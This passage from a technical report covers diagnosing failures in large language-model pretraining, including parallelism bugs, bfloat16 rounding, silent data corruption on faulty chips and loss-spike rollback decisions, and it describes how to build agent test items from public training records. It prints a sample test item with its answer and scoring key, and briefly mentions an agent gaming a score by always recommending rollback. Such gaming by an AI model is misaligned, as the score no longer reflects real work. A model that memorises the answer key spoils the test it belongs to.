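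On one GPU, `tp_rank` is 0, so the correct and faulty code do the same thing, and no one-GPU test can reproduce this bug, however long it runs. Two GPUs are enough. Comparing their weights before the first step takes seconds and shows whether the bug is present; the hard part is thinking to make that comparison. Training on the lost trillion tokens took about 1.8 × 10²² operations, which at 40 percent utilization is about 12,600 H100-hours, or at least $32,000.

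SmolLM3 also had a problem that looked like slow storage. Throughput kept dropping even after the data was on local disks. The data loader was building an index that grew with the number of steps, and switching to another loader solved the problem. An agent with a short task on a small dataset would be unlikely to see this slowdown either.

### BLOOM, Marin and AuroraGPT

BigScience, an open research collaboration, trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. Training began on 11 March 2022, according to BigScience (2022). The run used 384 A100 GPUs, with another 32 in reserve, and a script checked every hour whether training was running or scheduled. BigScience published written notes on the run, called chronicles, along with the training curves. For an earlier 13-billion-parameter model, it also uploaded the raw log every hour. A test-maker can recover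 more of what the engineers saw from these records than from written notes alone.

Marin, an open project that trains language models in public, has published a detailed retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Google's TPU chips. For about 70,000 steps the loss spiked often but recovered. Some outsiders told the team the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes were acceptable. At step 56,400 the team lowered the limit on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2. At step 72,200 it began limiting unusually large updates, because jumps in update size always came before jumps in the loss. Neither change stopped the spikes, and by step 80,000 the loss was no longer recovering from them.

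The team then rebuilt the optimizer's state, which helped for a few thousand steps, and tried another optimizer, but training eventually diverged. Finally, it added QK-Norm to the model. This normalizes the vectors that attention multiplies together to determine how much one token draws on another, so that their products cannot grow without limit. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens and the spikes disappeared. An 8-billion-parameter model and a trial run with 70 billion parameters had both been stable without QK-Norm, so stability in smaller or larger models had not reliably predicted stability in this one.

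Later, near step 190,000, the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text didn't change. This pointed to the data rather than the model. To shuffle N examples cheaply, the software used

p(x) = (ax + b) mod N,

which visits every example once but moves through the files in equal jumps. If a is very small or very large, neighbouring examples in a batch can come from neighbouring places in a file. Marin went back to step 160,000, switched to a better shuffle and replaced some of the mathematics data, and the shift didn't recur.

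The mathematics data had caused the model to score about 22 points below the weakest comparison model under the standard prompt for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The data contained the test questions in a different format, which made the model assign a lower probability to the standard format. An agent relying only on the principle that leaked answers raise scores would probably rule out this cause too early.

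The best 2026 record comes from AuroraGPT, a project at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) gives exact times for a hang on 23 May. The job logged step 37 at 21:06:41 and then nothing until a watchdog stopped it 30 minutes later, at 21:36:41. No error message identified a bad node, so the software replaced the machine running rank 0 without evidence that it was faulty. The software relaunched the job four seconds after the watchdog fired, and the job reached step 296 before its allotted time ran out at 21:57:49.

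The same project had a bug that appeared only with tensor parallelism. A model that gives equal probability to each of 256,128 possible tokens has a loss of ln(256,128), or 12.45. Without tensor parallelism, AuroraGPT's loss started near this value, at 12.95, as it should. With the model split over two GPUs, and after an update to the training library in April 2026, the reported loss was 1.07. The true value was 12.84, but the software had divided it by 12, the number of data-parallel groups, without first adding up the groups' losses. The error affected only the reported loss, and the model trained normally because the gradients were correct.

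Foreman and colleagues caught this immediately because they run a short, repeatable test after each library update and compare the results with a known baseline. Argonne National Laboratory's August lecture *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) describes a similar test that also compares gradient norm and memory use. OPT, SmolLM3 and AuroraGPT all had tensor-parallel bugs, and asking an agent to run a two-GPU comparison of this kind would take little compute.

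### Turning a record into a test item

An AuroraGPT run with a misleading loss curve makes a good example. The loss looked reasonable for more than 17,000 steps, but the model remained near chance on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test. An item could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Cut-off | Step 17,400, before anyone has inspected the weights |
| Material | Loss log, benchmark scores (about 0.27 on ARC-Easy throughout), code and full configuration, list of checkpoints |
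| Question | Give at most three causes in order of likelihood. For each, name the next check, the result you expect if you are right, and its cost in GPU-hours |
| Later finding | The weights were in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and small updates rounded to zero. All 25 normalization tensors had been exactly 1.0 since step 100 |
| Score for the cause | 3 points if rounding of the weights is ranked first, 2 if second, 1 if third |
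| Score for the check | 2 points for a check that would expose it, such as comparing an early checkpoint with a late one, tensor by tensor |

Bfloat16 numbers just above 1.0 are 0.0078 apart. A typical update was 0.000016, so adding it to a weight of 1.0 left the weight unchanged. Keeping the usual 32-bit master copy of the weights fixed this. The 20-billion-parameter model's ARC-Easy score then rose from 0.27 to 0.44 by step 800. Plausible wrong diagnoses include a broken evaluation script, bad data and too low a learning rate.

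The limit of three causes matters because an agent that lists twenty will usually include the right one. The test also needs some records in which nothing is seriously wrong, such as a spike that fades by itself. Otherwise, an agent could score well by always recommending a rollback.

The test-maker has to cut the record carefully to avoid giving the agent hints. Marin's table of starting settings, for instance, also lists the changes the team made after the spikes began, so an agent that sees the table learns what was tried. The test-maker has to rebuild the configuration as it was at the cut-off. Selecting too little evidence can also give hints. The engineers had the whole codebase and dozens of curves, so giving the agent only the five relevant files does much of the diagnosis for it.

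### Where such a test could go wrong

The answers are public, which is the most obvious problem. Current agents were probably trained on accounts of OPT's learning rates and the SmolLM3 seed, and may recognise either case from a few numbers. A test-maker can measure this by giving the agent only the run's name and asking what went wrong. Newer cases, such as AuroraGPT's, help until agents are trained on them too. Putting the same kind of bug into a different codebase is a longer-lasting fix, because recalling the original case then helps the agent but isn't enough to diagnose the bug.

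Records that give the wrong cause are harder to deal with. Marin's developers warn that their retrospective on the 8-billion-parameter model may contain minor inaccuracies because they wrote it after the run. The OPT paper reports only that SGD "plateaued quickly", but Zhang's fuller account shows that the team never tested it fairly. The instability that preceded Marin's switch to QK-Norm may have had more than one cause. The developers also warmed up the learning rate again when they made the switch, and they note that Meta seems to have trained larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm.

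Even the AuroraGPT item has this problem. Foreman and colleagues explain that the linear layers trained normally because their weights are around 0.02, where they say neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.000038 apart. But bfloat16 has eight significant bits, so the gap there is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012. An update of 0.000016 is less than half of that, so it rounds to zero as well. It would change only weights below about 0.008, or roughly 30 percent of the weights if they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. Frozen normalization weights are also a weak explanation for chance-level scores, since some language models train well without normalization weights. An agent that answered "most of the weights are not updating" would probably be closer to the truth than the written record, but it would lose marks under a marking key that required it to name the normalization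 layers.

The best protection is to use only cases in which someone removed the suspected cause, changed nothing else, and saw the symptom disappear. *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, a short report on a Marin run, comes close. The loss rose late in training, when the learning rate was low, and the team suspected very large weights in the output layer. They ran the same phase with and without a small penalty on the size of the outputs, and the penalty stopped the rise. This standard excludes the hang of 23 May. Replacing one machine and restarting worked, but restarting on the same machines might have worked too, and nobody knows the cause. The case could still test whether an agent admits that the evidence is insufficient.

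Most of these records lack raw telemetry. A logbook contains what an engineer thought worth writing down, which is already a partial diagnosis. Loss curves are the easiest missing data to find. Marin publishes live metrics, and honglu2875's *rig training logs* contains the complete logs of 342 small pretraining runs, with statistics for each layer. Diagnosing hangs and stragglers requires network counters and stack traces from every node, which these records don't provide. A test that replayed a cluster's full telemetry would be closer to the real job.

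Few organisations publish records of their training runs. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists six public logbooks from 2021 to 2023, and most concern models that are small by today's standards. Outsiders often know about failures at the leading companies only through hearsay. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms*, for example, repeats a story that GPT-4's training went badly at first because all-reduce operations used 16-bit numbers. Public records might yield a few dozen good test items. If an agent got half of 30 items right, its score would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, which is too wide to separate most competing agents. Companies with private logs could build much larger tests and publish only the scores, but outsiders would then have to trust the marking.

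Finally, an agent reading an old log can't run new checks on the training run, and diagnosis usually takes several. The test-maker can prepare results for the most likely requests, but not for an unusual request that might be better. Saved checkpoints help with this. *K2 Spike 2* describes checkpoints from two loss spikes in K2, an open language model, released alongside normal checkpoints from the same points in training. An agent could load both and look for the layers that differ.

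Some bugs can also be reproduced at small scale. The bfloat16 error needs one GPU and the SmolLM3 seed bug needs two, so an agent could investigate either one live for a few dollars. Zhang said that many of OPT's problems were hard to reproduce on smaller systems. For those, the test can grade only which check the agent chooses.

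## Silent data corruption: telling a bad chip from a bad program

The processors that trained SmolLM3 and AuroraGPT correctly executed faulty code, but processors can also malfunction. Silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong result without reporting an error, caused only six of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions. But it can take far longer to diagnose than a crash because it looks like a software bug or an unstable optimizer.

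### How a chip gets a sum wrong

*ML Accelerator Reliability* (Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues, 2025) lists three physical causes of silent data corruption. A particle strike can briefly disturb a circuit. Increased electrical resistance causes intermittent errors. Electromigration, in which current slowly moves metal atoms along a wire, does permanent damage. Error-correcting memory offers little protection because it checks stored values, not the arithmetic that produced them, so if a faulty adder calculates 1 + 1 = 3, the memory stores the 3 without detecting an error.

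The size of the error depends on which bit is wrong. In 32-bit floating point, flipping the last bit of 0.02 changes it by about two billionths, while flipping its highest exponent bit turns it into about 7 × 10³⁶.

Faulty chips often fail only on particular computations. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU at ByteDance. The correct answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰. The GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity, but only for inputs in certain ranges.

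Chips can also go bad during a run. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment had caught only a quarter of the company's confirmed cases, and 40 percent appeared after about a year of service. The vendor's analysis suggests that heavy computation gradually changes the circuits' resistance.

### From one GPU to every copy of the model

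Suppose four GPUs calculate gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the same weight. The all-reduce should give each of them the average, 2.5. If the third GPU calculates 3,000 instead of 3, all four receive 751.75. They then make the same wrong update, so their copies of the model still match, and comparing the copies would not reveal the error.

NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation) spreads further. Any sum that includes NaN is NaN, so one NaN gradient makes the gradient norm NaN. If the software then uses that norm to rescale the gradients, every gradient becomes NaN.

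A finite error in a gradient can affect training after the step where it occurs, because it remains in Adam's running averages. With the usual setting β₂ = 0.95, if one weight's gradient is 1,000 times too large for a single step, the running average of its squared gradients stays inflated for about 200 steps, and the weight learns more slowly during that time.

Errors later in the step are easier to detect. *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) describes how engineers at the AI company Adept compared checksums, short numbers computed from each machine's weights and optimizer state. If one machine makes a mistake while updating its weights, its checksum differs from the rest. Once, a third of the machines had one checksum and two thirds had another, because one machine had corrupted a piece of data in a ring all-gather and every machine after it in the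 ring received the bad version. The method needs duplicate copies of the weights and optimizer state, so it doesn't work with ZeRO's third stage, which leaves none.

### Google's replay method

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, on TPUv4 chips in several data centres. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. Its engineers made the training system deterministic, so that repeating a calculation on healthy chips gave exactly the same bits. They could then replay a calculation and look for the chip whose result changed. They also scanned idle machines for corruption and kept spare machines ready to take over.

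Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a faster way to find a faulty machine, which on earlier runs could take many hours and force engineers to repeat many possibly corrupted steps. The new system immediately repeats any step with suspicious metrics and compares checksums of intermediate results from each chip. It usually identifies a faulty chip within minutes. Google replayed about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those replays revealed real corruption. That is about one detected corruption per 6,700 steps, with roughly 16 false alarms for each. The replays are still worthwhile because a false alarm wastes little more than one repeated step. But the system replays a step only if its metrics look wrong, and corruption often leaves them looking normal.

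### Faulty nodes beside healthy ones

For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 nodes that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy node and trained the same model on both, using a compiler that fixes the order of operations. All the healthy nodes gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from faulty hardware.

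To study submodules, the researchers compared the output of every attention and feed-forward computation on the faulty node with the output on a healthy one. They then overwrote the faulty node's values with the healthy ones so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 nodes produced errors. On the worst node, 2.9 percent of forward attention values were wrong, while on several others fewer than one in a hundred million were. On one node, the average relative error among the wrong values reached almost 10¹³.

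To study gradients, they let each step finish and then copied the healthy node's weights to the faulty node. The gradient error never exceeded 5.1 percent of the true gradient's norm. It would matter even less in a large data-parallel run. Averaging over 256 nodes divides one node's error by 256 but typically reduces the gradient norm by a factor of 16 at most. The 5.1 percent would therefore fall to 0.3 percent or less, although averaging does not shrink infinity or NaN values.

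Without corrections, the weights drifted apart while the pretraining loss stayed almost identical. One node made no errors for 450 steps and then drifted quickly. Nodes with very different error rates drifted at similar speeds, which suggests that a small error is enough to change the path of training, much as a different random seed would.

A faulty node can change a model's weights without making the model less accurate. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions, most faulty nodes produced models about as accurate as the healthy node's. But on one node, the loss spiked near the end of training on one dataset, and accuracy fell from 90.8 percent to zero.

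The experiment probably understates how often submodule errors occur, because copying values between nodes leaves the chips less busy. One node that rarely failed under constant copying had wrong gradients at every step when the copying was less frequent.

*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025), a follow-up, used 12 faulty nodes. At a learning rate of 0.0005, the worst final loss was 0.17 percent above the healthy node's. At 0.005, the healthy node reached its best loss, but five faulty nodes did significantly worse, including one on which training diverged. Lowering the learning rate would therefore remove the symptom but leave the bad chip in the cluster.

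### Measurements from 2026

Lei and colleagues built a system that rechecks selected calculations during training. In 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, it found 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would have one incident every eight days, which is close to Google's estimate. An agent working for eight hours on one GPU would have about a 1 in 240,000 chance of encountering one.

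Only three of the 18 incidents caused visible training failures. All of them recurred on the same GPUs, which points to lasting defects rather than stray particles. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second as engineers removed faulty GPUs.

Other researchers inject errors on purpose. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that errors in the forward pass did lasting harm mainly when they affected queries and keys, the vectors that attention multiplies together. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, tested models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Their injected errors caused NaNs, brief loss spikes and lasting drift, and recomputing the latest step after an alarm was an effective remedy. But injected errors may not resemble real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*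 (2026) criticises software injectors for using hypothetical error patterns, and instead simulates faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU.

### Working through a jump in the loss

If the loss suddenly jumps or becomes NaN, the cause could be bad data, too high a learning rate, a kernel bug, a faulty chip or a race condition, in which the result depends on which parallel operation finishes first. The table shows the result each cause would typically produce in four checks. Any two causes differ in at least one column.

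| Cause | Exact rerun, same nodes | Exact rerun, other nodes | Same batch, earlier checkpoint | Slower reference kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Same jump | Same jump | Jump returns | Jump remains |
| Learning rate | Same jump | Same jump | Usually no jump | Jump remains |
| Kernel bug | Same jump | Same jump | Depends on the bug | Jump disappears |
| Race condition | Varies | Varies | Varies | Jump disappears |
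| Faulty chip | Usually varies | Jump disappears | Varies | Varies |

The first check is to rerun from a checkpoint saved before the jump. This is conclusive only if training is bitwise reproducible, which it normally isn't, because the order of additions affects rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Parallel operations can finish in a different order each time, and a broken network card can change the order in which an all-reduce adds numbers, so engineers have to set these orders in advance. ByteDance does this during normal training, and Zheng and colleagues report that it changes step time by less than 0.01 percent and cuts debugging time by 70 percent.

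At Adept, reruns in deterministic mode matched exactly until the first NaN, which came at a different step each time. This ruled out the data and the learning rate as causes. At ByteDance, six of ten runs started from the same checkpoint had loss spikes, at different steps.

To tell a race condition from a faulty chip, Elsen and colleagues next ran the same small deterministic job on every node separately. Within 1,000 seconds, one machine gave a different result, and after they replaced it, the main job ran for weeks without a NaN. If many machines had given results that differed from their own earlier ones, a race condition would have been more likely.

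Comparing ranks bit by bit is faster on a large cluster. ByteDance's SDCHunter, which Zheng and colleagues describe, splits the data-parallel groups in half and gives both halves the same batches. It then compares hashes of the data that passes between pipeline stages. If the hashes differ and no majority shows which half is wrong, SDCHunter runs a third copy on spare machines to find out. Training resumes within an hour without the suspect group, and a layer-by-layer comparison then finds the faulty GPU.

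Stress tests are the weakest check because many defective chips pass them, though a failure is good evidence of a bad chip. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, standard hardware tools caught 30 percent of defective GPUs, and the popular GPU-Burn test caught 20 percent. Lei and colleagues found that the vendor's tests caught two of eight faulty machines that had passed earlier screening.

| Check | Spare nodes? | Bitwise reproducibility? |
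|---|---|---|
| Rerun from the checkpoint | No | Yes, for a firm answer |
| Rerun on other nodes | Yes, unless the main job stops | Yes |
| Compare ranks bit by bit | Only to break a tie | Yes |
| Stress test | Only to keep the main job running | Only in the test itself |

A chip can be defective even if a rerun shows no fault. If a fault appears in a fraction p of replays, the chance that n replays all look clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). A 95 percent chance of seeing the fault therefore requires about 3/p replays, or 300 if it appears in 1 percent of them. The failure rates of ByteDance's defective GPUs ranged from every replay to one in 100 million.

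Software and hardware faults can also produce the same symptoms. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on about a thousand GPUs whose gradient norm went wrong after 3,000 steps. Experts spent five days changing settings and kernels without success. The cause was a seven-year-old race condition in a PyTorch kernel, which corrupted a few numbers on one GPU when rare token patterns occurred. The symptoms appeared at different steps across reruns, as they would with a bad chip. The OpGuard tool compares fingerprints of each operation's inputs and outputs in two runs and reports the first mismatch, which led engineers to the cause in about 15 minutes.

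In another of Zhou and colleagues' cases, a one-bit hardware error sent a token to the wrong group of experts. About 30 operations later, the program failed with an error about array shapes, and engineers took 14 days to diagnose it by hand. The reverse also happened at ByteDance, where a software bug that wrote outside its allotted memory set off an alarm for silent corruption.

### What an agent could conclude from logs

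An agent that sees only the loss and gradient norm could rank the possible causes but seldom settle on one. Google's 6 percent figure suggests that hardware is usually not to blame for a suspicious step. A sudden NaN should make a hardware fault seem more likely, since Elsen and colleagues say that modern models almost never go from normal to NaN in one step without a hardware problem. But a slow build-up doesn't rule out hardware, because on one of Pei and colleagues' faulty nodes, large gradient spikes and a rising loss preceded the NaN.

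System logs add little to the diagnosis. Meta (2022) warns that these errors leave no trace in them, and ByteDance's defective GPUs had normal temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts. Meta (2025) reports that Hardware Sentinel, which looks for anomalies in data from the company's machines, outperformed testing-based methods by 41 percent across its data centres. But when Zheng and colleagues applied that method to GPUs in training, it detected 17.5 percent of the defective ones, while monitoring the loss and gradient norm detected 25 percent. Neither approach identified which GPU was at fault.

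With logs of several deterministic reruns, an agent could draw much stronger conclusions. It could tell whether the anomaly repeats exactly, and per-machine checksums might even identify the bad node. Wrong values can appear in the calculations long before the loss changes, so the agent still couldn't reliably tell from the loss when the corruption began, and it would need a replay to choose which checkpoint to return to.

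An agent with permission to run jobs could carry out the whole sequence. Tools such as SDCHunter already do the comparisons, so the agent would be most useful for deciding when to start a replay and for reading the suspect kernel afterwards.

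## PaLM's loss spikes: judging a change to a live run

The loss can also jump when the hardware is healthy. Engineers must then decide whether to wait, return to an earlier checkpoint, or change the data or settings, and they never see what would have happened with a different choice. The best-known case is PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Google trained in 2022.

PaLM's loss spiked roughly 20 times. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on adjusting the batch size during training, reports that the engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. The PaLM paper (Chowdhery et al.) reports that they skipped 200 to 500 batches and that the loss did not spike again at the same point.

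The PaLM team tested whether bad data alone caused the spikes by training on the batches from around several of them, starting from a different, earlier checkpoint. The loss stayed normal, so they concluded that a spike requires a particular combination of data and model state. This doesn't show that skipping the batches was the only remedy. PaLM's training was bitwise reproducible, so replaying the same data from the same checkpoint would have repeated the spike, and the engineers had to change something. Shuffling the same batches might have worked just as well.

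Later work also suggests that bad data is not the whole explanation. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes experiments that provoked spikes in models with 162 million and 1.4 billion parameters. A few tokens with losses above 100 accounted for most of each spike. (If one token in a thousand has a loss of 100, the average rises by 0.1.) Leaving high-loss tokens out of training removed the spikes, but the models learned less well. The researchers found no pattern in the tokens that a filter could have used.

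*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, that saw the same batches in the same order. But the smaller model had 403 spikes in its final training history, and the larger one had 100. The smaller model's learning rate was twice as high, which may explain the difference.

### Why the loss jumps

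One proposed cause is growth in the attention logits. For a query q and a key k, the logit is

z = q · k / √d,

where d is the number of entries in each vector. A function called softmax turns the logits into weights that add up to 1. With logits of 2 and 1, two tokens get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. With logits of 200 and 100, the second weight is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the layer uses only the first token and receives almost no gradient that could correct this. Logits can grow quickly because queries and keys both come from trained weights, and doubling both sets of weights quadruples the logits.

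Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* that every run with logits above 10,000 diverged. But a large logit alone doesn't prove that something is wrong. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports logits of about 4,800 in a finished 7-billion-parameter model that works normally, and those logits barely changed in further training. An agent should therefore watch how fast logits grow.

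The output logits, from which the model calculates the probability of each next token, can drift too. The probability of token i is e^(yᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(y) over all tokens. Adding the same number to every y leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop the drift. Logits that become large lose precision in bfloat16, where neighbouring numbers between 64 and 128, for example, are 0.5 apart.

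A third possible cause is a stale second moment. Adam divides each update by the square root of v, a running average of the squared gradient. Suppose a weight's gradient has long been 0.01 and then jumps to 1 for ten steps. With β₂ = 0.999, v adapts so slowly that the tenth update is 6.5 times the normal size. With β₂ = 0.95, it is about normal. *COPUS* describes spikes of this kind when the batch size increases, because the learning rate rises immediately while v still reflects the old gradients. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes a chemistry model whose loss never recovered from its spikes. Lowering β₂ and moving the normalization layers prevented the spikes, but the developers made both changes together, so the effect of each is unclear.

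Low-precision arithmetic can also overflow. The largest FP16 number is 65,504, so e¹² overflows. Bfloat16 reaches about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is still less than e⁸⁹. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has attention layers that divide by a decay factor accumulated over 16 tokens. In *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes on the model's technical report, Diogenes explains that the logarithm of each token's decay cannot fall below −5. The sum of these logarithms over 16 tokens stays above −80, so the reciprocal of the accumulated factor stays below e⁸⁰, or 5.5 × 10³⁴, which fits in bfloat16.

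None of this explains why many spikes go away on their own. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates one possible reason with a model of two weights whose product has to match a target. Gradient descent overshoots when the learning rate times the curvature of the loss exceeds 2, so at the example's learning rate of 0.95, the curvature has to stay below 2.11. The loss rises tenfold within two steps, but the weights then land in a flatter region with a curvature of 2.01, and training settles down. Nobody has established whether spikes in large runs work this way.

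### Preventing spikes

Query-key normalization (QK-Norm), which rescued Marin's 32-billion-parameter run, limits the attention logits directly. If it rescales q and k to length √d, where d is the number of entries in each, their logit cannot exceed √d, or about 11.3 when d is 128. Learned scale factors can raise this limit. Z-loss limits the output logits by adding 10⁻⁴ × (log Z)² to the loss. This penalty is 0.01 when log Z is 10 and 1 when log Z is 100.

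Gradient clipping, which limits the gradient norm, is the most common safeguard against loss spikes, but it isn't enough to prevent them. PaLM used it throughout training and still had spikes. The 375-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model used clipping and also set β₂ to 0.95, yet its loss spiked hundreds of times.

Moonshot faced a harder version of the problem with the earlier *Kimi K2* (2025), a model with about a trillion parameters. Moonshot trained it with Muon, an optimizer that makes each matrix's update similarly strong in every direction. A model trained with Muon learns more from each token than one trained with Adam, but its attention logits explode more often. In a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, the logits soon passed 1,000. Moonshot could not use QK-Norm because K2's attention stores keys in compressed form and never fully reconstructs them during inference.

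The team therefore added a step called QK-Clip and named the combination MuonClip. After each update, QK-Clip finds the largest logit S in each attention head, one of the parallel units of an attention layer. If S exceeds a threshold τ of 100, it calculates γ = τ/S and, in ordinary attention, multiplies both the query and key weights of that head by √γ. For a logit of 400, γ is 0.25, so both sets of weights are halved and the logit falls to 100. Other heads are unchanged. K2's largest logits stayed at the cap early on and declined on their own after about 30 percent of training.

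Moonshot trained K2 with MuonClip on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. It trained the full model only once, so we can't tell how many spikes MuonClip prevented. In *Musec* (2026), a test on a small model, training diverged at the highest learning rate with MuonClip as well as with Muon.

For K3, Moonshot built more of the limits into the model. Kimi (2026) credits stable training to a set of changes that includes a separate Muon update for each attention head, a new way of spreading tokens over experts, and an activation function called SiTU. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) gives SiTU's formula as

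φ(g, u) = [4 tanh(g/4) σ(g)] × [25 tanh(u/25)],

where g and u are two numbers calculated from the layer's input and σ(g) lies between 0 and 1. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the result can never exceed 100 in size. Kimi's announcement doesn't separate the effects of the changes, so it is hard to say which ones mattered.

### Spikes in a 2026 run

Teams still have to decide whether to change a live run, even with methods for preventing spikes. DeepSeek reported no irrecoverable spikes and no rollbacks for its V3 model, which trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. But the largest K2-Horizon model (no relation to Kimi K2) trained on 15.1 trillion tokens and needed 40 rollbacks. Its final training history contains 154 spikes, and another 222 occurred in stretches of training that the team later discarded.

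These counts depend on the definition of a spike. The K2-Horizon team counted one whenever the loss rose more than five typical fluctuations above its recent median, so a one-step rise from 0.89 to 1.07 counted. Moonshot judged K2's curve by eye and might not have counted such a small rise.

An automatic monitor handled most of K2-Horizon's loss spikes. Every 30 minutes it checked for ten consecutive steps with losses above 0.97, including at least one above 1.2. If it found them, it restarted the run from the last checkpoint before them. This stopped working near step 199,540, where the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. Six replays from step 199,500 got that far, and five of them spiked again. Engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the run got past that point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The run restarted from step 200,500 more than 40 times before a rollback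 to step 200,000 got it past the new spikes.

The gradient norm predicted loss spikes only weakly. It was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike, when a rise of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9. In the first phase of training, at most one step in about 800 began a spike, so even after such a rise the chance was at most about 0.24 percent per step, and stopping the run would nearly always be a mistake.

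### Three ways to score a decision

If an agent recommends a rollback after the loss jumps, the simplest way to score it is to ask whether experts agree. This takes little effort and catches absurd answers, but experts respond to spikes in different ways. Google skipped data, Meta lowered OPT-175B's learning rate, and the K2-Horizon team usually just restarted. The Ling team skips the update and mixes its data into later batches (*Every FLOP Counts*, 2025). An agent that copied any one of these teams would look wrong to the others. Expert agreement can also favor a poor choice, since the K2-Horizon monitor's 40 restarts were standard practice, but continuing to restart after the first ten was probably a mistake.

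An evaluator can get closer to the missing comparison by branching, which means starting two copies of the run from the same checkpoint, applying the agent's change to one, and comparing them. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) does this on a small scale for attention that collapses in low precision, with different remedies applied at the same step. Limiting the queries and keys gave final losses of 3.67 and 3.70 in two runs, while a remedy applied inside the softmax gave 6.45 and 8.07. The difference is clear, but it comes from only two runs per remedy.

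In a large run, testing each option with one branch isn't enough. If K2-Horizon's engineers had replayed step 199,500 only once, they would have had about a one in six chance of seeing no spike. Even with five spikes in six replays, the 95 percent confidence interval for the probability of a spike is 36 to nearly 100 percent. Branches also have to be long enough to show whether spikes return. The rollback to step 196,000 looked like a complete success fifty steps after it had passed the danger zone, but the next spikes were only a few hundred steps away.

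The evaluator also needs a good measure of recovery. *EnergyCal* (2026), a paper on spikes with Muon-type optimizers, adds up how far the loss rises above its rolling median at each flagged step. But if the loss stays high, the median rises too and the detector stops flagging steps, so the paper also reports the final loss on held-out text.

An evaluator can score an agent's choice by its expected cost without running both options. The evaluator sets prices in advance and calculates the cost the agent should have expected given what it knew, so an agent that chooses recklessly gets no credit for being lucky.

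### Waiting or rolling back: an example

K2-Horizon uses about 23.6 billion parameters per token and 33.6 million tokens per step, so a step takes 4.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. At 40 percent utilization and $3 per GPU-hour, each step costs about $10. If the cluster has 2,048 GPUs, a ten-minute restart costs about $1,000.

The loss has been high for ten steps, and the last good checkpoint is 150 steps back. Rolling back means repeating those steps ($1,500) and restarting ($1,000). Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the spike returns and forces a second rollback of 2,000 steps. The second rollback would cost $21,000 including the restart, so it adds $2,100 to the expected cost. The total expected cost of rolling back, R, is $4,600.

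The alternative is to wait 100 steps, which costs W = $1,000 if the loss doesn't recover and the team has to roll back anyway. Let p be the chance of recovery and H the cost of any lasting harm from a spike that seems to heal. Waiting is cheaper if

(1 − p)(W + R) + pH < R.

| Chance of recovery | Wait, no lasting harm | Wait, lasting harm of $5,000 | Roll back now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5,040 | $5,540 | $4,600 |
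| 50% | $2,800 | $5,300 | $4,600 |
| 90% | $560 | $5,060 | $4,600 |

If there is no lasting harm, waiting is better whenever the chance of recovery is above 18 percent. If the harm is worth 500 steps of training, or $5,000, rolling back is better no matter how likely the loss is to recover. The choice therefore depends heavily on the lasting harm, H, which the loss curve doesn't show. The Ling developers report that narrow spikes of a few steps have minimal effect, while wide ones can push benchmark results close to chance. K2-Horizon became a competitive model despite the 154 spikes in its final history, which suggests that H is usually small for short spikes.

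It is also hard to estimate p. Half the spikes in the first phase of K2-Horizon's final history lasted four steps or fewer, but that history leaves out the stretches the team discarded, which included many of the worst spikes. An agent that learned only from final histories would therefore be too willing to wait. A spike that has already lasted ten steps is also less likely to be harmless than one that has just begun.

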